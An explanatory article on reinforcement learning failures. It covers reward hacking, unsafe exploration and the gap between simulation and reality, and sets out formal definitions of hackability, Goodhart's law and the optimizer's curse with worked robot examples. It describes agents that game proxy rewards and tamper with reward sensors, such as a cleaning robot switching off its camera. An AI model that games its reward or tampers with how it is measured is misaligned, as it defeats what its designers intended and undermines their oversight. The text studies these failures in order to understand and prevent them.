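# Reward hacking, unsafe exploration and the gap between simulation and reality in reinforcement learning

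## How a reinforcement learning agent is trained

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that rates the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward in the long run. The agent is not told the correct actions, unlike in supervised learning, where each training example includes the correct answer. Engineers have used reinforcement learning to play Atari games and Go, to control robots and communication networks, and to train language models.

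Reinforcement learning can go wrong in three ways, which later sections discuss in detail. An agent may collect its reward without doing what its designers intended (reward hacking). It may cause harm while still learning what its actions do (unsafe exploration). An agent that performs well in a simulator may also fail in the real world because the two differ (the reality gap). All three problems arise from ordinary features of training, and a very small robot is enough to illustrate them.

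### A robot that collects cans

In the textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe a mobile robot that picks up empty soda cans in an office. At each step, the robot's state is its battery charge, which is either high or low. Its controller then picks an action, which can be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, if the charge is low, drive back to base and recharge.

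What happens next depends partly on chance. Searching drains the battery, so a search that starts at high charge sometimes ends at low charge. A search that starts at low charge sometimes ends with a dead battery, and then someone has to rescue the robot and recharge it. Each move from one state to the next is called a transition. The reward is one point per can and minus three per rescue.

Sutton and Barto leave the remaining quantities as symbols. To work through the example with numbers, suppose that a completed search finds two cans on average and a period of waiting brings in one. Suppose also that a search begun at high charge leaves the charge high half the time, and that a search begun at low charge drains the battery half the time and then yields no cans. Searching at low charge is therefore worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 points on average, even though half of these searches succeed.

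A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state. "Search when the charge is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is "always search". A policy may also be random, such as searching with probability 0.7 and waiting otherwise.

Recharging gives no immediate reward but makes later searches possible, so a policy's score has to add up rewards over time. This total is called the return. Later rewards usually count for less, because each further step into the future multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. If γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the total stays finite even if the task never ends. Discounting also favours policies that reach rewards sooner. At γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after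 17. Murphy also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the task ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, a robot with γ = 0.9 plans as if the task will last about ten steps on average.

### The same thing in symbols

The can robot's task is a Markov decision process. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write such a process as a list of six things:

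$$(S, A, T, I, R, \gamma)$$

Here $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. $I$ gives the probabilities of the starting states, $R$ is the reward function, and γ is the discount factor. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. Real sensors often don't provide all of this information. A robot in a maze may see only the wall in front of it, and many places in the maze look the same.

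The return of a policy π, in the form that Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use, is

$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma)\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma\, R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots\,\big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ means the average over all the ways things might go under π. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ therefore turns a total into an average reward per step.

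Now group the terms of that sum by what the robot was doing, rather than by when it did it. The weight that piles up on each pair of state and action is the policy's occupancy measure:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P_\pi(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

It records how often the policy visits each pair, with later visits discounted, and its entries sum to one. The return is then the average reward weighted by occupancy:

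$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

For example, suppose the can robot starts at high charge, with γ = 0.9, and follows a policy of searching at high charge and recharging at low. Let $h$ be the share of discounted time at high charge. The first step contributes 1 − γ = 0.1. After that, the robot reaches high charge from half of its searches and all of its recharges, so $h = 0.1 + 0.9\,(0.5h + (1-h))$, which gives $h$ = 0.6897 and leaves 0.3103 for low charge. Without discounting, the shares would be 0.6667 and 0.3333, since discounting gives more weight to the starting state. Searching at high charge is worth 2 points and recharging is worth 0, so the return is 0.69 × 2, or about 1.38 points per step.

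Other policies visit other pairs:

| Policy | Occupancy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Search at high charge, recharge at low | search/high 0.69, recharge/low 0.31 | 1.38 |
| Search at high charge, wait at low | search/high 0.18, wait/low 0.82 | 1.18 |
| Always wait | wait/high 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Always search | search/high 0.55, search/low 0.45 | 0.88 |

Some authors drop the factor 1 − γ, including Skalse and colleagues, and Karwowski and colleagues in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). At γ = 0.9, this makes every return ten times larger but doesn't change the ranking of policies.

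The weighted-average form is useful because it separates the occupancy measure, which depends only on the policy and the environment, from the reward. One can therefore hold a policy's occupancy measure fixed and calculate what the policy would have scored under a different reward function. In Karwowski and colleagues' geometric description, the occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces, whose corners belong to policies that never randomise, and a reward function defines a direction in that space. Finding the best policy means going as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

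### Learning without knowing the numbers

An agent in training does not have the table above, so it has to learn by acting how often a search drains the battery and how many cans a search brings in. In a problem this small, a program can store a running estimate of long-run reward for each pair of state and action, and improve each estimate as results come in. Larger problems have far too many states for this, so deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network instead. The training algorithm makes small adjustments to the network's parameters so that choices which led to high return become more likely. Skalse and colleagues describe this as a search that produces a series of candidate policies and tends towards higher reward. The search may never reach the best policy, and its progress can be erratic.

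An agent that learns by acting must choose between exploiting what it knows, by taking the action that looks best so far, and exploring, by trying something else. Suppose the robot's first search finds no cans. A robot that only exploits would then wait forever, earning 1.00 per step when it could earn 1.38, and would never discover its mistake because it would never search again.

The simplest way to make an agent explore is the epsilon-greedy method. With a fixed probability ε (epsilon), say 0.1, the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it takes the action it estimates to be best. It therefore keeps trying every action and improving its estimates.

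But a random choice does not depend on what the action might do. The can robot has three actions at low charge, so with ε = 0.1 it will search there about once in thirty visits, even after it has learned that this is a bad idea. Over a thousand visits, that means about 33 searches and 17 rescues. For a can collector, this only means that someone has to walk down the corridor a few times to fetch it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) point out in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such exploration rules do nothing to avoid danger, and that a robot helicopter exploring this way may fly into the ground.

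### The reward designers want and the reward they write down

In practice, an agent's designers have to write its reward. The true reward is what they want, whether or not they can state or measure it. The proxy reward is the one the agent trains on.

Suppose the can robot's designer forgets to account for rescues and gives one point per can. Occupancies do not change with the reward, so "Search, then recharge" still gets 1.38. "Always search" now gets 0.55 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 = 1.55, since a search at low charge still brings in one can on average. "Always search" was the worst policy in the table and is now the best, and a competent training algorithm will find it without any malfunction. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on the definition, and the next section compares several.

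Designers often choose a proxy deliberately because the agent reaches the real goal too rarely to learn from it. In chess, the outcome arrives once per game, and a beginner that moves at random against a decent opponent loses nearly every time, so almost every game gives the same uninformative score. Rewarding captured pieces would give feedback much sooner, but Sutton and Barto warn that the agent might learn to take pieces even when that loses the game. They advise rewarding only the win, which is sound if the designer can wait for the agent to start winning.

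Sometimes the real goal takes too long to check. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot whose true objective is how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. No one will spend hours inspecting every training example, so the designer uses a quicker check, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor.

Some goals are hard to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to cover arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and more, each with the right weight. In a traffic simulator that they study, the true objective is short commutes for everyone, with average vehicle speed as a proxy. This proxy is reasonable while people drive as they usually do, because higher speeds then go with shorter commutes, but training changes how the cars drive. Designers can also train a second model to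 predict human ratings and use its predictions as the reward, as developers of language models often do. These predictions are still a proxy, and they may be unreliable on behaviour unlike anything the raters saw.

In Sutton and Barto's account, the formalism also assumes that the reward is computed outside the agent, which cannot change the computation at will. But some sensor or circuit has to compute the reward, as Amodei and colleagues note, and an agent with a wide enough range of actions might interfere with it (reward tampering).

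### Why training happens in simulators

Learning by trial and error takes many trials. If each search took ten minutes, a million steps would take the can robot 19 years. A simulator, a program that takes an action and returns the next state and reward, can run through them far faster, and engineers can run many copies at once. Simulated crashes also do no damage. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of drones, which cannot crash thousands of times in the real world to learn. Amodei and colleagues suggest that agents explore as much as possible in simulation, but they expect that some real-world exploration will always be necessary because no simulator captures a complicated situation perfectly.

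A small error in the simulator can lead training to a bad policy. Suppose the reward again counts rescues, but in the simulator a search at low charge drains the battery one time in ten, when the true figure is one in two. In that simulator "always search" earns about 1.65 per step and beats every other policy. On the actual robot it earns 0.88, less than the robot would get by waiting. The fault lies in the simulator's transition probabilities, since the reward was right and training found the best policy for the simulator.

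### The 2016 list of problems

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* collected most of these worries and gave them common names. Researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley wrote it to discuss accidents in machine learning without relying on extreme scenarios about superintelligence. The paper lists five problems and illustrates each with the office-cleaning robot.

Two of the five problems start from a wrong objective. Avoiding negative side effects means keeping the robot from doing damage that its objective doesn't penalize, such as knocking over a vase to clean faster. Avoiding reward hacking means keeping it from earning its reward by a trick, such as switching off its own vision so that it sees no mess.

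In the third, scalable oversight, the designers know what they want, but checking for it often is impractical, so the robot has to behave well with little feedback. For example, it should throw out stray candy wrappers but not stray phones, and it can only occasionally ask whether anyone has lost something.

The last two problems can arise even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new actions without causing disasters. A cleaning robot, for example, may test mopping strategies but should never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Robustness to distributional shift means behaving sensibly in surroundings that differ from those in training, as when a robot that learned to clean offices has to clean a factory floor.

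Moving an agent from a simulator to the real world is also a distributional shift. Amodei and colleagues discuss simulators under safe exploration, as a place where an agent can make mistakes without causing harm.

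## What counts as reward hacking

Most people would call it reward hacking when the can robot, rewarded for cans but not penalised for rescues, learns to search all the time. Defining reward hacking in general is harder, because any two rewards differ in some way and few trained policies are optimal under the true reward. Two formal definitions have shaped the discussion, and some cases count as reward hacking under one but not the other.

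### Two rewards that rank policies differently

Skalse and colleagues define hackability as a relation between two reward functions. Fix an environment and a set of policies that the agent might end up with. Rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ are hackable if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the return under one and lowers the return under the other. Otherwise they are unhackable, even if some change raises one return and leaves the other unchanged.

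The definition from Skalse and colleagues depends only on whether a change in policy could ever increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. They deliberately left training out of it because nobody can predict which policies a training algorithm will pass through.

Their example is a household robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: attic, bedroom and kitchen. A reward is a list of three numbers, one per room in that order, and the return is the sum of the numbers for the rooms it cleans.

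| True reward | Proxy | Decisive comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 1, 0] | No pair of policies reverses | Unhackable |
| [1, 1, 1] | [1, 0, 0] | Attic alone: proxy 1, true 1. Bedroom and kitchen: proxy 0, true 2 | Hackable |
| [1, 1.5, 2] | [1, 1, 1] | No pair of policies reverses | Unhackable |
| [1, 1.5, 3] | [1, 1, 1] | Attic and bedroom: proxy 2, true 2.5. Kitchen alone: proxy 1, true 3 | Hackable |

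The proxy [1, 1, 0] ignores the kitchen but still can't be hacked, because if one policy beats another by a point on this proxy, the kitchen can at most cancel that point in the true reward. The proxy [1, 0, 0] can be hacked because it ignores two rooms that together outweigh the attic. The proxy [1, 1, 1] counts rooms, which works as long as the kitchen is worth no more than the attic and bedroom combined, which is 2.5 points. It fails when the kitchen is worth 3 points. The proxy is the same in the last two rows, so a designer couldn't have spotted the problem by inspecting it.

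An unhackable proxy guarantees only that a gain in proxy return never comes with a loss in true return. A robot trained on [1, 1, 0] still has no reason to clean the kitchen.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The results in the table assume that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If it can choose at random, the safe proxies are no longer safe. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten. The first robot scores higher under the proxy [1, 1, 0], by 1 to 0.9, but lower under the true reward [1, 1, 1], by 1 to 1.9. Counting rooms fails in the same way when the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2]. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward, while cleaning only the kitchen, nine times in ten, scores 0.9 on the proxy and 1.8 on the true reward.

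Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. The proof rests on the weighted-sum form of the return, which makes return linear in a policy's visit counts (the occupancy measure without the factor 1 − γ). If a change of policy shifts the visit counts by $d$, the two returns change by

$$\Delta J_1 = \sum_{s,a} R_1(s,a)\, d(s,a), \qquad \Delta J_2 = \sum_{s,a} R_2(s,a)\, d(s,a)$$

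Each reward can be drawn as an arrow in the space of visit counts. Moving along the arrow raises that reward's return, and moving against it lowers the return. If the two arrows point in different directions, some shift $d$ goes partly along one and partly against the other, so it raises one return and lowers the other, which is enough for hackability.

The last step is to show that both ends of the shift correspond to real policies. If a policy gives every action some probability in every state, small changes to those probabilities can move the visit counts slightly in any direction the environment permits, so both policies exist.

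A proxy can escape in only two ways. It can give every policy the same return, in which case there is nothing to learn from it, or it can rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. (The paper's abstract gives only the constant case, but the theorem includes both.)

The result doesn't depend on policies that no sensible training run would produce. It still holds if the agent is limited to policies whose proxy return is within a fixed margin of the best, however small the margin. It also holds for nearly deterministic policies, such as those that give one action 99% probability in each state. This is because both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a second proof using gradients: unless the two returns increase fastest in the same direction at every policy, a small change to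 some policy raises one and lowers the other.

Finite sets of policies, such as the set of all deterministic policies, are different because a small change to one policy may produce a policy outside the set. For finite sets, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true reward has at least one unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. One can find such a proxy by treating the true reward as a vector and gradually rotating it until it points the opposite way. Every ranking has reversed by the end, but two policies must tie before they can swap places. Stopping at the first tie therefore gives a reward that ranks some policies as equal but reverses no rankings.

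This argument needs a condition that the original theorem omitted. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the requirement that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are only two policies, for example, the first tie includes both, so the resulting proxy is constant.

The exception is of little practical help to designers, because the method starts from the true reward, which they usually can't write down, and because many deep reinforcement learning algorithms train stochastic policies.

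The impossibility result is less alarming than it sounds, because a definition under which nearly every proxy is hackable can't separate dangerous proxies from tolerable ones. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts policies with low proxy return and high true return as evidence against a proxy, although training is unlikely to find them. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change. The definition also counts differences too small to matter. They suggest that future definitions could ignore small reversals, or weight each one by the chance that training encounters it. For now, they recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, and checking the policy before deployment.

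### How bad is bad enough?

In the conference talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) points out that the everyday notion of reward hacking doesn't specify what makes a reward a reasonable proxy or how poor the true return must be before the result counts as hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues use a base policy to specify both. The base policy represents the behaviour that the designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour that supplied the data for learning it.

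A reward $\tilde R$ is a proxy for the true reward $R$ if the two correlate over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{base}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, \tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} \cdot \frac{R(s,a) - J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r > 0$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each pair of state and action weighted by the base policy's occupancy measure. The σ terms are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the same weights. Reward hacking then occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy ends up with less true return than the base policy:

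$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{base}}, R)$$

The proxy itself is hackable if an optimal policy for it falls below that line.

The correlation requirement excludes the case where an agent is trained on the negative of the true reward, $\tilde R = -R$. True return will collapse, and the pair is hackable under the definition of Skalse and colleagues because every strict preference reverses. But $-R$ was never a good measure of the true reward, so this isn't a case of a good measure breaking down under optimization pressure. Its correlation with $R$ is $-1$ under every base policy for which a correlation exists, so it doesn't qualify as a proxy.

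The requirement also allows the two rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches. In the traffic simulator from the previous section, training on speed alone produced autonomous cars that blocked the on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely but is something human drivers hardly ever do. True return fell from −2,280 for the base policy, a standard model of human driving, to −57,380. In a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the proxy rewarded saving money on insulin, it fell from −72,600 to −599,000. In all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward under the base policy, but training on the proxy led to a lower true return than the base policy achieved. They also use the definition to derive a way to prevent hacking, which a later section describes.

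Whether a policy counts as reward hacking now depends on the choice of base policy, as the can robot example shows. The trained policy is "always search", with a true return of 0.88. The table compares it with four possible base policies. The random base policy chooses with equal probability among the available actions, of which there are two at high charge and three at low charge.

| Base policy | Correlation of proxy and true reward | Base policy's true return | Is "always search" reward hacking? |
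|---|---|---|---|
| Search at high charge, recharge at low | 1.00 | 1.38 | Yes |
| Choose at random | 0.84 | 1.11 | Yes |
| Always wait | Undefined, since the reward never varies | 1.00 | No verdict |
| Always search | 1.00 | 0.88 | No |

The rewards, the robot and its behaviour are the same in every row, but the verdict changes with the base policy. There is a case for this, since an office whose old robot always searched has lost nothing by training a new one that does the same. But it also means that nobody can say whether an agent hacked its reward until someone names a base policy, and that almost no behaviour would count as reward hacking if the base policy were bad enough.

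Most cases that meet the newer definition also meet the one from Skalse and colleagues. If training raises the proxy return above the base policy's but lowers the true return below the base policy's, the base and trained policies are a reversed pair in Skalse and colleagues' sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) accordingly describes the newer definition as less strict, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bases its training method on the same idea of a correlated proxy.

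The nesting can fail when policies tie under the proxy. Suppose the base policy for the household robot spends equal time on all three rooms and on resting. The unhackable proxy [1, 1, 0] then correlates with the true reward at about 0.58. A robot that cleans only the attic and bedroom is optimal for this proxy, but its true reward is 2, compared with 3 for the base policy. This is reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, even though the proxy and the true reward don't rank any pair of policies in opposite orders.

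A policy can also fall below a base policy without doing harm, since it can be worse than a very good reference and still be worth having. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) raise this objection in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* and propose comparing an agent with what would have happened if nobody had deployed it. Without a can robot, no cans are collected and no rescues are needed, so the return is 0. "Always search" earns 0.88, so the office is better off with it than with no robot, even though it is a reward hack.

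Marklund and colleagues grade bad outcomes by adding a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to what people want. In their small grid world, the value is about 7.8 without the agent and 0 for the unrelated course of events, so an agent that lowers the value to 3.9 is halfway to a catastrophe. Because this scale measures damage regardless of its cause, it can't replace a definition of reward hacking, but it helps readers avoid treating every hack as a disaster.

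### Neighbouring failures and welcome surprises

Comparing the return on the training reward with the true return distinguishes reward hacking from most of what people confuse it with.

An incompetent agent, such as a can-collecting robot that drives into walls, does badly on both the proxy and the true reward. Read literally, Laidlaw and colleagues' inequality would include this robot if it had been trained on a correlated proxy, because the inequality requires only that the true return be below the base policy's. One should therefore also check that the proxy return went up. In practice, incompetence and reward hacking can be hard to tell apart, because agents often learn a hack imperfectly. Skalse and colleagues note that many known examples of reward hacking are not optimal even by the proxy.

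In goal misgeneralisation, the training reward is correct but the agent learns the wrong goal from it. Suppose the can robot trains in an office where the charger is always in the kitchen. It may learn to go to the kitchen when its battery runs low, which earns the same reward as going to the charger. If someone then moves the charger, the robot still drives competently to the kitchen, and its battery runs out. It now scores poorly even on the training reward, whereas a reward hack would still score well. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* summarises work by Langosco and colleagues on agents that earn high reward in training but pursue unintended objectives once deployed. The best-known experiment uses the game CoinRun and is covered in the later discussion of transfer.

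Reward tampering is harder to separate from reward hacking, because it is a kind of reward hacking. The office-cleaning robot that switches off its camera tampers with the process that produces its reward. One that sweeps the dirt under a rug hacks its reward without tampering, since the camera still works and accurately shows a clean floor. Skalse and colleagues consider the boundary imprecise. If the state includes the condition of the camera, a reward function could in principle penalise switching it off, and tampering would then be another behaviour the designer forgot to penalise. The distinction still matters when fixing the problem, because a better reward function doesn't help if the agent can overwrite the function's output.

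A surprising action is not evidence of reward hacking. In 2016, in the second game of its match against the champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge as move 37. Players learn to make that kind of move on the third or fourth line. David Silver, one of AlphaGo's developers, recalls in *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, that onlookers suspected the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo won the game. It was rewarded for winning, which was also what its designers wanted, so the move was not reward hacking. Human players have since adopted ideas from such programs and improved.

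The same search process that finds moves no human would try will also find hacks. AlphaGo's Move 37 was not a hack because the scoring rule of Go leaves little room for argument about who won. Outside games, people can disagree about what the true reward was.

### The circuit that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an experiment that used evolutionary computing rather than reinforcement learning, with a fitness score in place of a reward. A program repeatedly rewired a board of ten transistors through a grid of electronic switches, tested each physical circuit and bred new ones from the best. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. He wanted to avoid capacitors, the usual timing component, because large ones are hard to put on a chip.

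Transistors almost never oscillate by chance, so when Layzell rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, evolution had nothing to start from. He then rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, and added credit for getting close to the target frequency and holding it steady. The equipment took 20 samples over 2 milliseconds.

Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed a weak signal with an unstable frequency. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial, and the waves stayed steady enough for 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

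If the true reward is a working oscillator, this looks like reward hacking, because the circuit scored highly without being an oscillator. Showing that it meets the formal definitions is harder. The switches have finitely many settings, so the impossibility theorem doesn't settle whether it does, and one would need to find two circuits that the two rewards rank in opposite orders. A radio and a crude but genuine oscillator that it outscored would be such a pair, but Bird and Layzell don't give the scores side by side.

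The other definition needs a base policy. If the base is the random circuits that evolution started from, the radio is no worse than the base, because nearly all of those circuits also fail to oscillate. There is also little correlation to measure between the proxy and the true reward, since the true reward hardly varies among circuits that fail. If the base is instead a conventional oscillator designed by an engineer, the radio performs far worse than the base.

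It is also unclear whether the score or the environment was at fault. Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacks into those that exploit a flawed score and those that exploit a poorly constrained environment, though they call the boundary fuzzy. They put the radio in the second group, but Bird and Layzell attribute it to a score that rewarded amplifiers even when the output was noise, which suggests the first. Either shielding the laboratory or changing the score might have prevented the radios.

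The radio wasn't a case of tampering, since the circuits didn't interfere with the frequency meter. Some circuits in Layzell's earlier experiments came closer to tampering. They used the oscilloscope that measured them as a path to ground, though it still gave accurate readings, and they stopped working when someone unplugged it.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. Their paper presents it as only the second device to have built itself a new kind of sensor in the way that natural evolution does, after an electrochemical "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958. The circuit belongs with Move 37 if it is judged as a sensor. But it remains a hack of the 
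original task, because Layzell had set out to evolve an oscillator and people wanted a sensor only after they had seen the result.

### The humanoid that didn't use its feet

The second hard case is easier to count as a success from the start. In a standard simulated task, a humanoid robot has to move forward as fast as it can, and the trial ends if its torso drops below a set height. The limit saves computing time and cuts long stretches of thrashing on the floor out of the training. Batra and colleagues, whose account appears in *AI Finds A Way*, removed the limit. Their algorithm searched for many different gaits rather than one fast one, and classified them by the share of time each foot touched the ground.

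The researchers expected that it would be impossible for both feet to spend no time on the ground. Without the height limit, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, torso and hands in the air and both feet off the ground nearly all the time.

If the goal is walking, sliding quickly on the hips is a hack. Forward speed is the proxy and an upright gait is the true reward, and the slide scores higher than a slow walk on the proxy but lower on the true reward. It also counts as a hack when compared with a base policy that walks upright. But Batra and colleagues had removed the limit to see what the search would find, and it found a gait in a category they had expected to stay empty. That is a good result for a search meant to produce variety, and calling it a hack judges it by the benchmark's usual purpose instead of theirs.

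The case also shows why Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to an environment and a set of policies. Batra and colleagues made the slide possible by removing the height limit, without changing the reward for forward speed. The limit had implicitly required the robot not to fall, since a robot that fell could earn no more reward. Anyone who tested speed as a proxy with the limit in place could not have seen the slide.

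## Why more optimisation makes a flawed reward worse

A hackable proxy can be harmless if training never reaches the policies that score well on the proxy but poorly on the true reward. More optimisation makes training more likely to reach them, because a longer or wider search tries more policies and keeps whichever scores highest on the proxy.

### Choosing the highest score

Suppose someone tests ten equally good policies, and each result has an independent error drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each result is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 too high on average, because the policies differ only in their errors and picking the highest result picks the highest error. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect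 to be disappointed.

The curse also affects options of unequal value, as Ben-Haim (2019) proves in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. The chosen option, which has the highest score, scored at least as high as the truly best option, and its true value is no higher. Its error (score minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the best option's error. Since the best option's error averages zero, the chosen option's error averages at least zero.

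The winner's average error grows to about 2.5 for 100 policies and 3.2 for 1,000, according to the formulas in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. But these policies are all equally good, so the error doesn't lead to a worse choice.

If the policies differ in quality, picking the highest score helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out by how much. Let $X$ be a policy's true value and $Z$ an independent error, both normal with mean zero, and let $\hat X = X + Z$ be the proxy score. Then

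$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

If true values and errors are equally spread out, half of the winner's score comes from its true value. That true value keeps rising as the search widens, though more slowly than the score. But when Gao and colleagues optimised language models against a learned reward, the true reward first rose and then fell, and independent normal errors can't produce that fall.

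Heavy-tailed errors can. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extremely large values are rare but much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose that scores are exact, except that one policy in a thousand triggers a glitch that adds a huge amount to its score. Suppose also that glitches vary so much in size that the largest one always decides the winner. If true values have a standard deviation of 1, the winner's average true value is as follows:

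| Policies compared | With normal errors (standard deviation 1) | With rare glitches |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

A designer who compared only 100 policies would rightly prefer the score with glitches. Among 10,000 policies, at least one almost certainly has a glitch, and the highest-scoring policy is no better than one picked at random.

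In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a similar result for training that penalises a policy for moving away from the starting model. With light-tailed errors, relaxing the penalty lets the best policies reach any level of true reward. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high proxy reward but no more true reward than the starting model. They report that the reward models they measured looked light-tailed, but warn that future ones may not be.

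The policy with the highest proxy score can be worse than a random policy only if large errors go together with low true value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses such a case, in which the expected true value falls to its minimum as the proxy score rises. In the paper's example, it falls faster when the errors have a lighter tail, so tail thickness is a poor guide to the danger once errors depend on true value.

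The can robot's proxy has this kind of error. It is wrong only about searching at low charge, which it overvalues by 1.5 points because it leaves out rescues. It therefore overstates any policy's return by 1.5 times the policy's occupancy of that state-action pair. For "always search", this is 1.5 × 0.45, or about 0.67 points.

Real training differs from choosing among independent scores. Policies that behave alike have nearly the same error, so a million slight variants are equivalent to far fewer than a million independent draws. Smith and Winkler point out that shared errors weaken the curse, and that it vanishes if two equally good options always have the same error. But training also keeps adjusting the policy in whatever direction raises the proxy, so once searching at low charge raises it, the robot does so more and more. Running more episodes averages out bad luck but doesn't reduce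 this error.

If the proxy is learned from human comparisons, more comparisons make it more accurate, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model training as a choice among responses whose true rewards are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ. They prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

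where $K$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (its Kullback–Leibler divergence), $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this limit and risks exploiting errors in the proxy. Raising the limit is expensive. If $p$ is 1, doubling the limit that a thousand comparisons allow takes several trillion comparisons. A formula of this shape also fitted the authors' experiments with language models closely.

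### Running out of harmless improvements

Goodhart's law is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar remark about monetary policy in 1975. Majka and El-Mhamdi credit Keith Hoskin with the present wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularising it. In reinforcement learning, the law describes cases where the true return rises with the proxy at first, then falls as optimisation continues.

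*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* explains the fall in true reward without any random error. The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope (a shape with flat faces), and a reward is a direction in it. With two states and two actions in each, the polytope is two-dimensional, so it can be drawn on paper.

Suppose the can robot now works in an office and a kitchen, and a coin flip decides where it goes next, whatever it does. In the office it can do nothing or search the desks, which yields two empty cans. In the kitchen it can do nothing or raid the fridge, which yields one full can that belongs to somebody. The proxy reward is one point per can. The true reward also gives two points for searching the desks, but it deducts three for raiding the fridge.

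A policy now comes down to two numbers. Let $x$ be the share of office visits on which the robot searches, and $y$ the share of kitchen visits on which it raids the fridge. Each number runs from 0 to 1, so the policies fill a square. The robot spends half its time in each room, so the returns are

$$J_{\text{proxy}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x + y), \qquad J_{\text{true}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(2x - 3y)$$

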